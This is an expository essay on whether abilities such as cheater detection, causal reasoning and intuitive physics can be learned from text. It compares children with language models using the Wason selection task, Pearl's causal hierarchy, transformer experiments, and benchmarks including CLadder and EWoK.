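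### The Wason selection task

The most disputed evidence for an innate reasoning module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

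Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, and 46 per cent chose A and 4.

In another version of the task, you are a police officer in a bar, checking the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 18". Each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other. The logic is the same, but the answer seems obvious.

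| Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes |
| K | Coke | No |
| 4 | 24 years old | No |
| 7 | 16 years old | Yes |

*Reason and less* reports success rates of about 6 per cent for arbitrary rules and about 80 per cent for rules like the one about beer. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a smaller gap, with fewer than 20 per cent of people solving standard versions with arbitrary rules and more than half solving versions with rules like the beer one.

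Cosmides and Tooby explain the gap by an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters, whom they define as people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Cooperation can't last unless people can recognise and exclude cheaters, so selection would have favoured such a mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby designed their experiments to rule out simpler explanations, such as familiarity with the rule. Familiarity isn't enough, because fewer than 25 per cent of people solve the puzzle for everyday rules such as "If a person goes into Boston, then that person takes the subway". It isn't necessary either, because most people solved the puzzle for an unfamiliar rule. In that version, men in a tribe had to have a tattoo before they could eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, and most people correctly chose to check the man eating cassava root and the man with no tattoo.

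Their strongest evidence comes from reversing the rule. Suppose you want to buy a watch for $10. You could say "If I give you $10, then you give me your watch", or "If you give me your watch, then I'll give you $10". To catch sellers who cheat, you would check those who took the money and those who kept their watches. Those cards are also the logically correct ones for the first wording, but not for the second, which is false only if someone hands over a watch and gets no money. People choose the same two cards for both wordings, which suggests that they are looking for cheats rather than applying logic.

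### Other explanations for the result

Even if people do look for cheats, they could have learned to. Cosmides and Tooby report the same pattern in several countries, including among the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow food in the Ecuadorian Amazon. But people everywhere exchange goods and favours and get cheated as children, so experience could produce the same pattern everywhere. Cosmides and Tooby also cite patients with schizophrenia who reasoned poorly in other ways but could still detect cheaters. This dissociation runs in only one direction, so the patients might have kept the ability simply because it is easier.

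Sperber and Girotto doubt that the task measures reasoning at all. They think people choose whichever cards seem relevant once they understand the question, and that the right wording can make the correct cards stand out for any kind of rule. In one of their examples, the prince of an imaginary country denies that it has economic problems and says, "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". Seventy per cent of people correctly checked the person of working age and the person without a job. Only 25 per cent succeeded when the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job. The first claim makes readers think of unemployment, a familiar idea with its own name, while the second brings no such exception to mind.

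Nobody in the story takes a benefit without meeting a requirement, so people can do well on the task without a cheater detector. Another of their results is less decisive. When a rule required travellers to East Africa to have a cholera vaccination, 62 per cent of people chose the right cards. Only 15 per cent did when the rule was no longer in force and they had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway. We would expect the same fall if people had a cheater detector, since nobody can cheat on a rule that no longer applies.

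Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied in 2000 that when a specialised system and a general one both apply to a problem, the specialised one should take over. If so, the task is poor evidence that the specialised system exists, because the general one could produce the same success. Sperber and Girotto also accept innate modules. They attribute judgements of relevance to an evolved module for understanding what speakers mean, which they regard as part of theory of mind.

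### The exchange between Alexander and Yudkowsky

In an online conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky published in January 2023, Scott Alexander asked why most children whose parents punish them for stealing learn not to steal, rather than just not to get caught. He suggested that a general learner might also learn not to steal, because a five-year-old who tries "don't steal if you'll get caught" would misjudge when that is, get caught and settle on "never steal".

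Yudkowsky thought that evolution had supplied the parts from which children build a conscience. He compared this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the change, but responding to it takes more innate machinery than always growing a thick coat. As evidence that people aren't blank slates, he said that they solve a problem better when it involves detecting cheating than when it involves letters and numbers, and that the conventional explanation was a built-in cheater detector. He called this a "slightly less facile answer" and said that his actual answer was the entire field of experimental psychology.

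Several commenters objected. One thought that modern machine learning had more or less refuted the inference from the Wason task to a separate innate module, because something like GPT could produce the same results, but admitted to not having thought this through. Another expected GPT to have modules that reflected the structure of its training data. Their example was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures, which developed a neuron that responds to Spider-Man without anyone designing it.

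A third commenter replied that this was a different topic. One question is whether the genome builds separate systems for physics, social life and so on, or a single general learning algorithm. Another is whether a general learner ends up with separate parts once it has learned. If it does, those parts are learned, and the general-learner side of the debate is still right. Finding separate parts for physics and social reasoning in a language model would answer only the second question. It would also weaken any argument that people's modules must be innate simply because they are modules.

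### Language models on the same task

One commenter tried the puzzle on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. It failed a standard version ten times out of ten, but solved a version about hot or cool stoves and hands on or off them nine times out of ten. The stove version doesn't involve cheating, because people who touch a hot stove burn their own hands. However, its question asked how to "check if anyone has their hand on a hot stove", which names both correct cards, so a model could get it right by choosing the cards mentioned in the question.

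More careful tests have found a similar gap. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems that the models couldn't have seen in training. They required both people and models to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models. The difference was clear for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had learned only by predicting text. However, the large models generally did better than people and made different mistakes.

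*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine post-trained models on 160 problems. Every model did better on rules about what people must or mustn't do than on descriptive rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 97.5 per cent of the problems with "must" or "mustn't" rules and 52.5 per cent of the descriptive ones. But the descriptive rules paired arbitrary things, while the others made practical sense, so the word "must" may not explain the gap. One of the sensible rules required nurses to wear gloves if blood was spilled. By Cosmides and Tooby's account, a cheater detector shouldn't help with a safety rule like that.

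Some of the models' mistakes also suggest that they take a shortcut by choosing the cards that the rule mentions. This gives the right answer for "If the floor is wet, visitors must not run", because the rule mentions running and the "running" card is one of the correct choices. For "If the floor is wet, visitors must walk", the shortcut would wrongly pick "walking". On rules about obligations, gpt-oss-20b chose the second correct card 95 per cent of the time when only the second half of the rule contained "not", but 55 per cent when neither half did. People have a similar tendency, which psychologists call matching bias.

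Chinchilla's result is good evidence that a system can do better on realistic rules without an innate cheater detector. It is weaker evidence that people lack one, because Chinchilla learned from human writing. If evolution made people quick to notice cheating, they would write about it often and clearly, and a general learner could pick up the pattern from their text. The reversed watch rule would be a more revealing test than overall accuracy, because people's answers to it depart from logic in a particular way.

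### Modules that culture builds

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed that many of people's specialised mental mechanisms come from culture. Gerrans illustrates this with reading. Skilled readers have a specialised ability with its own area of the brain, and damage can impair it selectively. Yet writing is a recent invention, so evolution can't have provided a reading module. Children build one by learning which letters go with which sounds, with a lot of help from adults.

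Heyes argues that imitation, language and mind reading (her term for theory of mind) develop in much the same way. Children start with general learning mechanisms and some slight biases, such as a tendency to look at faces, and learn the rest from other people. She thinks language comes before mind reading. Adults constantly say things like "she thinks that the teddy bear is in the toybox", which teaches children that thoughts are hidden causes of behaviour and how to put one person's thought inside a sentence about another's.

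The main difficulty is that chimpanzees and infants who can't yet talk sometimes look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object to be. Heyes explains this as a simple association between the person and the place where the object was when that person last looked at it. Gerrans notes that her approach needs a separate explanation for each such experiment, which critics find messy.

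If Heyes is right, text is a promising source for theory of mind, because much of what teaches children about beliefs is already in words. A network trained on text could learn from some of the same material, and might even develop a specialised part for it, as people do when they learn to read. But children can also watch faces and interact with people who respond to them, and text provides neither. Her account gives less reason to expect a network to learn intuitive physics from text. Infants seem to expect objects to be solid long before anyone could explain it to them, so they can't have learned it from language.

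### How much children and models have to learn from

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. If we assume that a child hears 15,000 words a day, the child has heard about 27 million by the age of five, so Chinchilla's training text contained more than 35,000 times as many. If learning some rule of grammar required a kind of sentence that appears once in every 100 million words, most five-year-olds would never have heard one, but Chinchilla's training text would contain about 10,000.

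A model could therefore learn the rule from text even if every child needed innate help with it. So innate knowledge in children doesn't show that text lacks the information. Evolution may also have made some knowledge innate because learning it is slow or dangerous. Cosmides and Tooby note that people can be wary of snakes without having seen anyone die of a snake bite. Books contain many warnings about snakes, so a language model can learn about this danger from text.

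Counting words also leaves out much of what children have to learn from. They see, touch and move things, and they inherit the results of natural selection among different designs, across millions of people and thousands of generations. Yudkowsky estimated how much information a child could inherit this way. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. He supposed that 90 per cent of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest controls the brain's wiring, which leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion connections. That is the size of 3.75 million 16-bit weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model.

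His percentages are guesses, and one commenter asked whether the argument would change if the total were ten or a hundred times larger. Even 750 megabytes would be far too little to specify each connection. Whatever is innate must therefore be compact, and much of it is probably ways of learning rather than finished knowledge. One commenter imagined those megabytes as learning algorithms, a rough wiring plan and a set of rewards, much like the code a developer writes before training a network. On this view, infants may start with useful preferences like the orbit network's and still have to learn a great deal about how cups fall.

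A network trained on only 27 million words of the speech children hear would be a fairer comparison with a five-year-old than Chinchilla is. If it learned the disputed rules of grammar, that would count strongly against the claim that children hear too little to learn them. If it failed, the reason could be that it lacked innate structure, or that it lacked everything a child sees and does while people are talking.

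## Can causal structure be learned from text?

A toddler can learn what a light switch does by flipping it, but a text-only model can't run experiments like this. Many researchers who study causality think this is a serious handicap, because observation alone is usually not enough to find out what causes what. If A and B tend to occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates (the correlation is 0.79). This is presumably because richer countries have more of both, but the figures would fit equally well if eating chocolate helped people win Nobel Prizes.

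### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal knowledge into three levels. *Association* concerns which things tend to occur together. *Intervention* concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an imaginary drug. The three recorded variables are whether a patient takes the drug, has high blood pressure and survives. A quarter of patients also have an unrecorded natural resistance to the disease. Of these, 95 per cent have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes it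 survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

Of 10,000 patients, 2,900 take the drug, and 2,150 of those (74 per cent) survive. Among patients who don't take it, 32 per cent survive, so the drug looks excellent at the level of association.

To find the effect of an intervention, we replace the doctors' decisions with a fixed choice and leave everything else alone. Pearl writes the resulting probability of survival as P(survival | do(drug)). If everyone took the drug, only the 2,500 resistant patients would survive, or 25 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. The drug does more harm than good overall, and the patients who took it did well because doctors mostly gave it to resistant people.

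A counterfactual question is how many of the 4,830 patients who died without taking the drug would have lived if they had taken it. The answer is the 105 who were resistant, or about 2 per cent.

### What the records leave open

Someone with only the records of drug use, blood pressure and survival couldn't work this out. Exactly the same records could come from a world in which the drug itself raises blood pressure and no hidden factor affects both who takes it and who survives. But in that world, 74 per cent of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 32 per cent if nobody did.

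Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost every causal model, even complete data at one level are not enough to answer every question at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Experiments have the same limitation with counterfactuals. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients who get a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Someone who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

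The theorem applies to data without further assumptions, and one extra fact can let us calculate the drug's effect without an experiment. Suppose we know that doctors prescribe the drug because of high blood pressure, and that nothing else links their choice to survival. We can then compare patients who have the same blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, all those with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6 per cent of the others. Since 23.75 per cent of all patients have high blood pressure, the survival rate if everyone took the drug would be 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25 per cent, which is correct.

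### Reports of other people's experiments

Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict what they passively observe can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that a learner can passively receive data about interventions. For example, in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then works out that eating a cake will get her into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller. A model that reads this receives a description of an intervention and its result, along with some reasoning about what another action would do, without doing an experiment itself.

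This reply is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or higher. Text contains such knowledge, as in the sentence "Doctors prescribe this drug for high blood pressure", which supplies much of what the patients' records leave out. Even Zečević and colleagues, who are sceptical about language models, describe this as a possible loophole in the theorem.

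However, a report of an action isn't always as informative as an experiment. In the drug example, doctors chose which 2,900 patients got the drug, but the results were misleading because the doctors based their choice on a symptom associated with resistance. Reports of actions are more useful when the choice was unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, as in a randomised trial, or when the writer explains why the person acted. Stories about switches and dropped cups often meet one of these conditions, but stories about diets and schools often don't, because people who choose an unusual diet or school tend to differ from other people in many ways.

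The reports also have to be reliable. Zečević and colleagues point out that a model learning from written statements will learn false ones too. Writers also choose what to report. Someone who takes a herbal remedy and recovers is more likely to write about it than someone who takes it and stays ill.

### A network that learned causal models from strings

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested their idea with an invented language that describes simple causal models. Each causal model has four variables, V₁ to V₄, and calculates each one from those before it:

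Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, where the sum runs over every i less than j.

Here Uⱼ is normally distributed noise, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the direct effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. Each of the ten weights can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible causal models. Each model has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as ARTQ.

The language has two kinds of string. A data string names a causal model, sets up to two variables to chosen values, and lists the noisy values that result. For example, one data string sets V₃ to −1.5 in the model ARTQ and lists −1.3 as the resulting value of V₄. An inference string contains a counterfactual question and its exact answer, given as a mean and standard deviation for each variable.

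Answering such a question requires working out the noise from the observed values, making the change and recalculating. Suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is the noise, and that V₁ was 1 and V₂ was 1.2. The noise must have been 0.2, so if V₁ had been 3, V₂ would have been 3.2.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, they gave it about 3,000 data strings each but no inference strings. When they then asked it counterfactual questions about those causal models, its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. Its average error was about the same, 0.017, on the causal models for which they had given it both kinds of string.

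The network can't have memorised the answers for the 1,000 causal models, because its training text didn't contain those answers. It must have learned each model's effects from the data strings, and combined them with a method of counterfactual reasoning that it had learned from the other models.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal models' weights inside the network by training linear probes on its activations just after it had read a model's name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the seventh layer, the probes' accuracy ranged from 45 per cent for the effect of V₁ on V₄ to 100 per cent for the constant in V₁. The network's answers were nearly perfect, so it must either store some weights in a form that a linear probe can't read or work them out later in the string.

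Finally, they edited the activations. In one example, they adjusted the third layer until the probe decoded the effect of V₁ on V₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to match the altered causal model. This is evidence that the network uses the information the probe decodes, although the probe was right about that effect only 40 per cent of the time at that layer.

### What the invented language makes easier

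The strings contain no lies, always name the causal model they describe, and always show whether somebody set a value or only observed it. During training, the network also saw more than 170 million inference strings with exact answers. By contrast, people write a lot about what might have been but can rarely check whether they are right.

The design also removes the need to tell cause from effect. V₁ can influence V₂ but not the reverse, and no hidden factor affects two variables at once. A statistician who knew this could estimate all ten weights from observations alone with ordinary regression. The network wasn't given these restrictions, but it could learn them from the other 58,049 causal models.

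Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that prediction may be enough for causal models to emerge in a network. Their experiment is strong evidence that the training objective doesn't rule this out, but much weaker evidence that ordinary text contains enough of the right information in a usable form. In an online thread about the work, Butkus (2025) lists as an open question whether the findings extend to real language models.

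A later experiment, reported in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), did include hidden common causes. It used 45 tiny networks trained to predict the next token. The networks learned that once the common cause is known, knowing one of its effects doesn't help predict another. They also applied this in contexts partly withheld from training. But this is a pattern of association, so it doesn't show that the networks could predict the result of an intervention.

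### Causal links between moves

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) looked for causal structure in networks trained on real games of Othello and chess. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. For each game, a table of attention weights records how much the network uses each earlier move when processing a given move.

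In a linear causal model, a similar table gives each variable's total effect on every later one. If the first move affects the second with a strength of 0.5, and the second affects the third with a strength of 0.4, the first has a total effect of 0.2 on the third, even with no direct link between them. Rohekar and colleagues treat the attention table as a table of total effects. They use it to test whether two moves are still related after accounting for other moves, and remove the link if they aren't. In one Othello game, Black's first move flipped a disc that made Black's second move possible. The resulting graph linked those two moves and correctly showed no link between Black's first move and White's reply.

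They then gave the networks random legal games, which differ greatly from the games people play to win. The Othello network chose a legal move 95 per cent of the time on average, but only 88 per cent after 15 moves. In both games, legal moves were more common when the attention weights produced a clear causal graph. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and disabling the heads with the clearest graphs did more damage than disabling those with the least clear ones.

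These findings show a correlation between clear graphs and good play, but a familiar type of position could make both more likely. The method also assumes that attention behaves like a linear causal model. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention captures only associations, and that inferring causes from them requires further assumptions.

One of those assumptions is safe in a game, since a later move can't cause an earlier one. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, can similarly rely on the order of events when they use next-token models to find causes in sequences such as vehicle diagnostic records. But ordinary text can mention an effect before its cause, as in "The street was wet because it had rained."

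### Words as difference makers

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) offers a philosophical account of how a network could learn causes from varied text. He compares training to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. For example, to find out which switch controls a light, you flip one switch at a time and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch made the difference.

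Pietsch applies this to sentences about translation. In a sentence that gives the German for "dog" as "Hund", changing "German" to "French" changes the last word to "chien", but changing "the English word" to "the English token" has no effect on it. A network that hasn't learned both facts will predict some sentences badly and have a higher loss. Given enough variety in the text, training should therefore teach the network which words make a difference.

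He thinks the same logic protects a network from mistaking correlations for causes. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and people in raincoats appear alongside a wet street 95 per cent of the time. A network that relies on raincoats to predict a wet street will make mistakes it could avoid by relying on rain.

Rain makes people wear raincoats and also makes streets wet. When a text mentions rain, a model can predict the wet street from the rain alone. If a story mentions only the raincoats, a good predictor should use them to guess that the street is wet. Next-token prediction therefore rewards the use of correlations whenever writers leave out the cause. A network could still learn that handing out raincoats won't make the street wet, but it would have to learn that from other text.

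*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) supports this worry with a proof and experiments. Transformers trained in the ordinary way did not learn to base their predictions only on causally relevant earlier tokens, and more data and larger networks didn't solve the problem. A modified training method did much better when conditions differed from those in training, which suggests that the information was available but ordinary training didn't make full use of it.

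On Pietsch's argument, comparing two sentences is informative only if nothing else relevant has changed. He accepts that the text may omit the speaker's psychology and surroundings, which also limits how well a reader can recover the speaker's meaning. He expects the causal structure of text to match that of the world only if developers choose the training text well.

### The causal parrots objection

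Zečević and colleagues agree that text contains causal facts, but they think language models only recite them. A scientist could measure altitude and temperature in many cities and infer that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, whereas a model can read this on Wikipedia. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the relevant fact and giving that answer reduces its training error.

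Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network is a counterexample if the conjecture is meant to cover every network trained on next-token prediction, because it gave correct answers that no training string contained. The conjecture could still describe most of what large language models do. It also describes a lot of human knowledge, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer were told so and have never studied the evidence. A better way to test whether a model is a parrot is to ask it a new question that it can answer only by combining facts it has been told.

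Zečević and colleagues asked language models questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 such questions correctly, and all 20 when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly without examples. But an earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the questions may have been in its training data.

### Tests that try to separate recall from inference

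In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a benchmark designed to make recall less useful. A program generates yes-or-no questions from a causal graph and a set of probabilities, and can produce new ones on demand. Some questions use nonsense words or contradict common sense. GPT-4 scored about 62 per cent that year, compared with about 50 for guessing. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini on a sample of 100 questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program, and current reasoning models regularly scored over 90 per cent.

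Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87 per cent. Many questions give the probability of an outcome without and with a treatment, then ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. A model can nearly always get these right by comparing the two numbers. In the drug example, comparing 32 per cent with 74 per cent would lead a model to wrongly recommend the drug.

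They also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, without which the questions have no definite answer. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, which shows that a model can ignore the graph and still score almost as well on the benchmark. This doesn't show that the models ignore the graph when they have it, because comparing the two probabilities is a reasonable way to guess when no other information is given.

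Two other findings are harder to reconcile with general causal reasoning. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar design and wording. And four models that had probably seen little or no CLadder material scored between 52 and 64 per cent before training on 16,000 examples, and above 94 per cent afterwards. The smallest improved about as fast as the largest, which suggests that they were learning the quirks of the questions. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so Clarke and colleagues think the leading models have probably learned the same quirks.

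Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tested recall more directly by replacing words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂, while keeping the causal graph and the probabilities the same. On CLadder's questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent. Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion weights, lost 6.7 points on average. The small models' accuracy fell most on familiar subjects such as vaccines and barely changed on questions that already used nonsense words. The models seem to have been using information from their training about smoking or vaccines.

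However, Yu and Zhou made the models answer without writing out any reasoning, and most were only a little better than chance to begin with. Accuracy fell much further on two other benchmarks, by up to 30 points, but these falls are difficult to interpret because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a symbol. A question about what would have happened if X₁ had fallen into the X₂ can't be answered without knowing whether X₂ was a lake or a haystack. People also reason better about familiar subjects, as the Wason task shows, so we would expect a humanlike reasoner to lose some accuracy.

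All the current models in these tests have also had post-training. A more informative test would take a model trained only on text and ask it about cases like the drug, in which the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer. Each case would come in two versions with identical probabilities. In one version of the drug case, doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, and in the other, the drug causes high blood pressure. A model that only compares the two numbers would give the same answer to both versions.

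## Can intuitive physics be learned from text?

Intuitive physics is perhaps the hardest human ability to learn from text. People often write about causes because their readers don't already know them, as when a doctor explains which drug works. They have much less reason to write that a cup left on a table stays there, or that a spoon doesn't pass through the bottom of a bowl. Words also describe movement only roughly, so even written descriptions of events leave out much of the physical detail.

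### What writers leave out

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of bananas typically being yellow and wheels typically being round, which anyone can see but few people bother to write down. Suppose that 95 per cent of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, and that writers mention the colour of one yellow banana in 1,000 but one green banana in 10. For every 100,000 bananas, writers would mention 95 yellow ones and 500 green ones, and a learner that only counted phrases would conclude that most bananas are green.

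A better learner could partly correct for this, because obvious facts affect what people write about other things. A shopper who complains that the bananas are still green expects them to change colour. "She caught the cup just in time" makes sense only if the cup would otherwise have hit the floor.

Imprecise descriptions of movement are harder to make up for. A marble that rolls off a table 80 centimetres high takes 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. It lands 8 centimetres from the table if it was rolling at 0.2 metres per second, and 24 centimetres away at 0.6. Most writers would call both speeds slow. Someone watching the marble would know roughly where to put a hand to catch it, but someone who only read that it rolled slowly wouldn't.

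There are therefore two kinds of physical knowledge to separate. Verbal knowledge covers questions such as whether a cork will float or a dropped glass will break, while quantitative simulation predicts where and when the marble will land. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Battaglia and colleagues that people have an internal physics engine, which runs rough, probabilistic simulations of the next few moments. To judge a leaning stack of books, for example, a person might run several slightly different simulations of the next second and notice how often the stack falls. If this is right, a text-only model could give the same verbal answers as people without having such an engine. It could also learn from textbooks how to calculate where the marble lands, but people can catch marbles without knowing the formula.

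### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a good test of how much perceptual knowledge people can get from words, because people blind from birth can't learn about it by touch. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. These results contradict the empiricist philosophers who supposed that people born blind would lack any deep knowledge of colour. Blind people seem to have learned from conversation why things have the colours they do more reliably than which colours those are, as we might expect if speakers leave out the obvious.

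Other studies show the limits of this knowledge. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age shared sighted people's impression that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly.

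People can also give similar answers using different parts of the brain. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that the similarities between colours affect activity in the visual cortex in sighted people, but in language-related regions in blind people. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reports that blind people are more sensitive than sighted people to statistical patterns in how words are used, which fits the idea that they rely more on language to learn what words mean.

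These findings are strong evidence that language contains a great deal of perceptual information, at least for a human learner. They are weaker evidence that language teaches falling and support, because blind people can also learn about these by lifting, dropping and stacking things. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants used gestures as often as sighted ones to represent objects that people handle, but less often for animals and for objects that people don't handle. Nobody has studied a person who learned about solid objects from words alone.

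### Sensory knowledge in language models

Language models come closer to that case. Ilya Sutskever's remark that text-only models know red is more like orange than like blue has some experimental support. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words' representations in text-trained models with the distances between the colours themselves, on a scale designed to match human vision. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Ivanova and colleagues cite this work as evidence that text-trained models can acquire much perceptual knowledge, but also that how they represent physical features depends on how much people talk about those features.

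Colour may be unusually easy, since people often compare colours in words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of concepts. The researchers collected models' ratings of about 4,442 words that people had already rated. The scales covered emotion and other abstract qualities, the senses, and how much a person uses parts of the body such as the hands or feet. The researchers then compared which words the models' ratings and people's ratings placed close together. Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives the example that "pasta" and "roses" may have similar ratings for smell, but "pasta" is closer to "noodles" in appearance and taste.

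The models matched people best on the abstract scales, less well on the sensory ones and worst on the bodily ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that language alone could teach a model about emotion and even about how easily people can picture something, but only a limited amount about sensation and movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images, matched people better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which weren't. The improvement was in dimensions related to vision, so images are a plausible cause, though the newer models also differed in other ways.

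The weak result for movement suggests that intuitive physics may be hard to learn from text, since people learn about weight and force partly by pushing and lifting things. But a model could misjudge how much people use their hands with a cup and still know that a dropped cup falls.

Results also depend on how a model is asked. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list the properties of abstract concepts. No model's lists correlated with people's above 0.37, while people's lists correlated with each other's above 0.9. The models did better when asked to rate sensory and emotional properties directly, and a search inside Google's Gemma models found features related to some of those properties. A model may therefore have perceptual knowledge that it doesn't show when it writes freely, perhaps because the people it learned from didn't write it down either.

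### Physical knowledge put into words

The EWoK benchmark tests verbal knowledge more directly. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, such as:

- **Contexts:** "Ana dropped the cup" and "Ana lifted the cup"
- **Targets:** "The cup is moving toward the ground" and "The cup is moving away from the ground"

The model doesn't have to answer a question. The researchers calculate the probability it gives to a target T after a context C by adding up the log probabilities of the target's tokens:

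log P(T | C) = Σ log P(tₖ | C, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

The model should give "toward the ground" a higher probability after "dropped" than after "lifted", and the reverse for "away from the ground". Each comparison is worth half a point, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. Because each comparison uses the same target in two contexts, a model can't succeed just by giving the more common sentence a higher probability.

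Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models on 4,374 items and collected ratings from 1,262 people. People scored 0.95 overall and the best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80. Falcon-40B without instruction tuning scored 0.78, so nearly all of the model's ability came from next-token prediction. Scores varied widely between topics.

| Subject | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
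| Social interactions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Material dynamics (such as folding and pouring) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Physical dynamics (such as rolling and sliding) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Physical interactions (such as dropping and lifting) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Material properties (such as transparency) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Physical relations (such as relative size) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
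| Spatial relations (such as left and right) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The models scored above chance on every physical subject, but mostly lower than on social ones, as we would expect from reporting bias. The gap doesn't seem to come from the models losing track of which object was which, because items that tested a concept by swapping two objects or people were no harder than other items once the researchers had controlled for the subject and other features.

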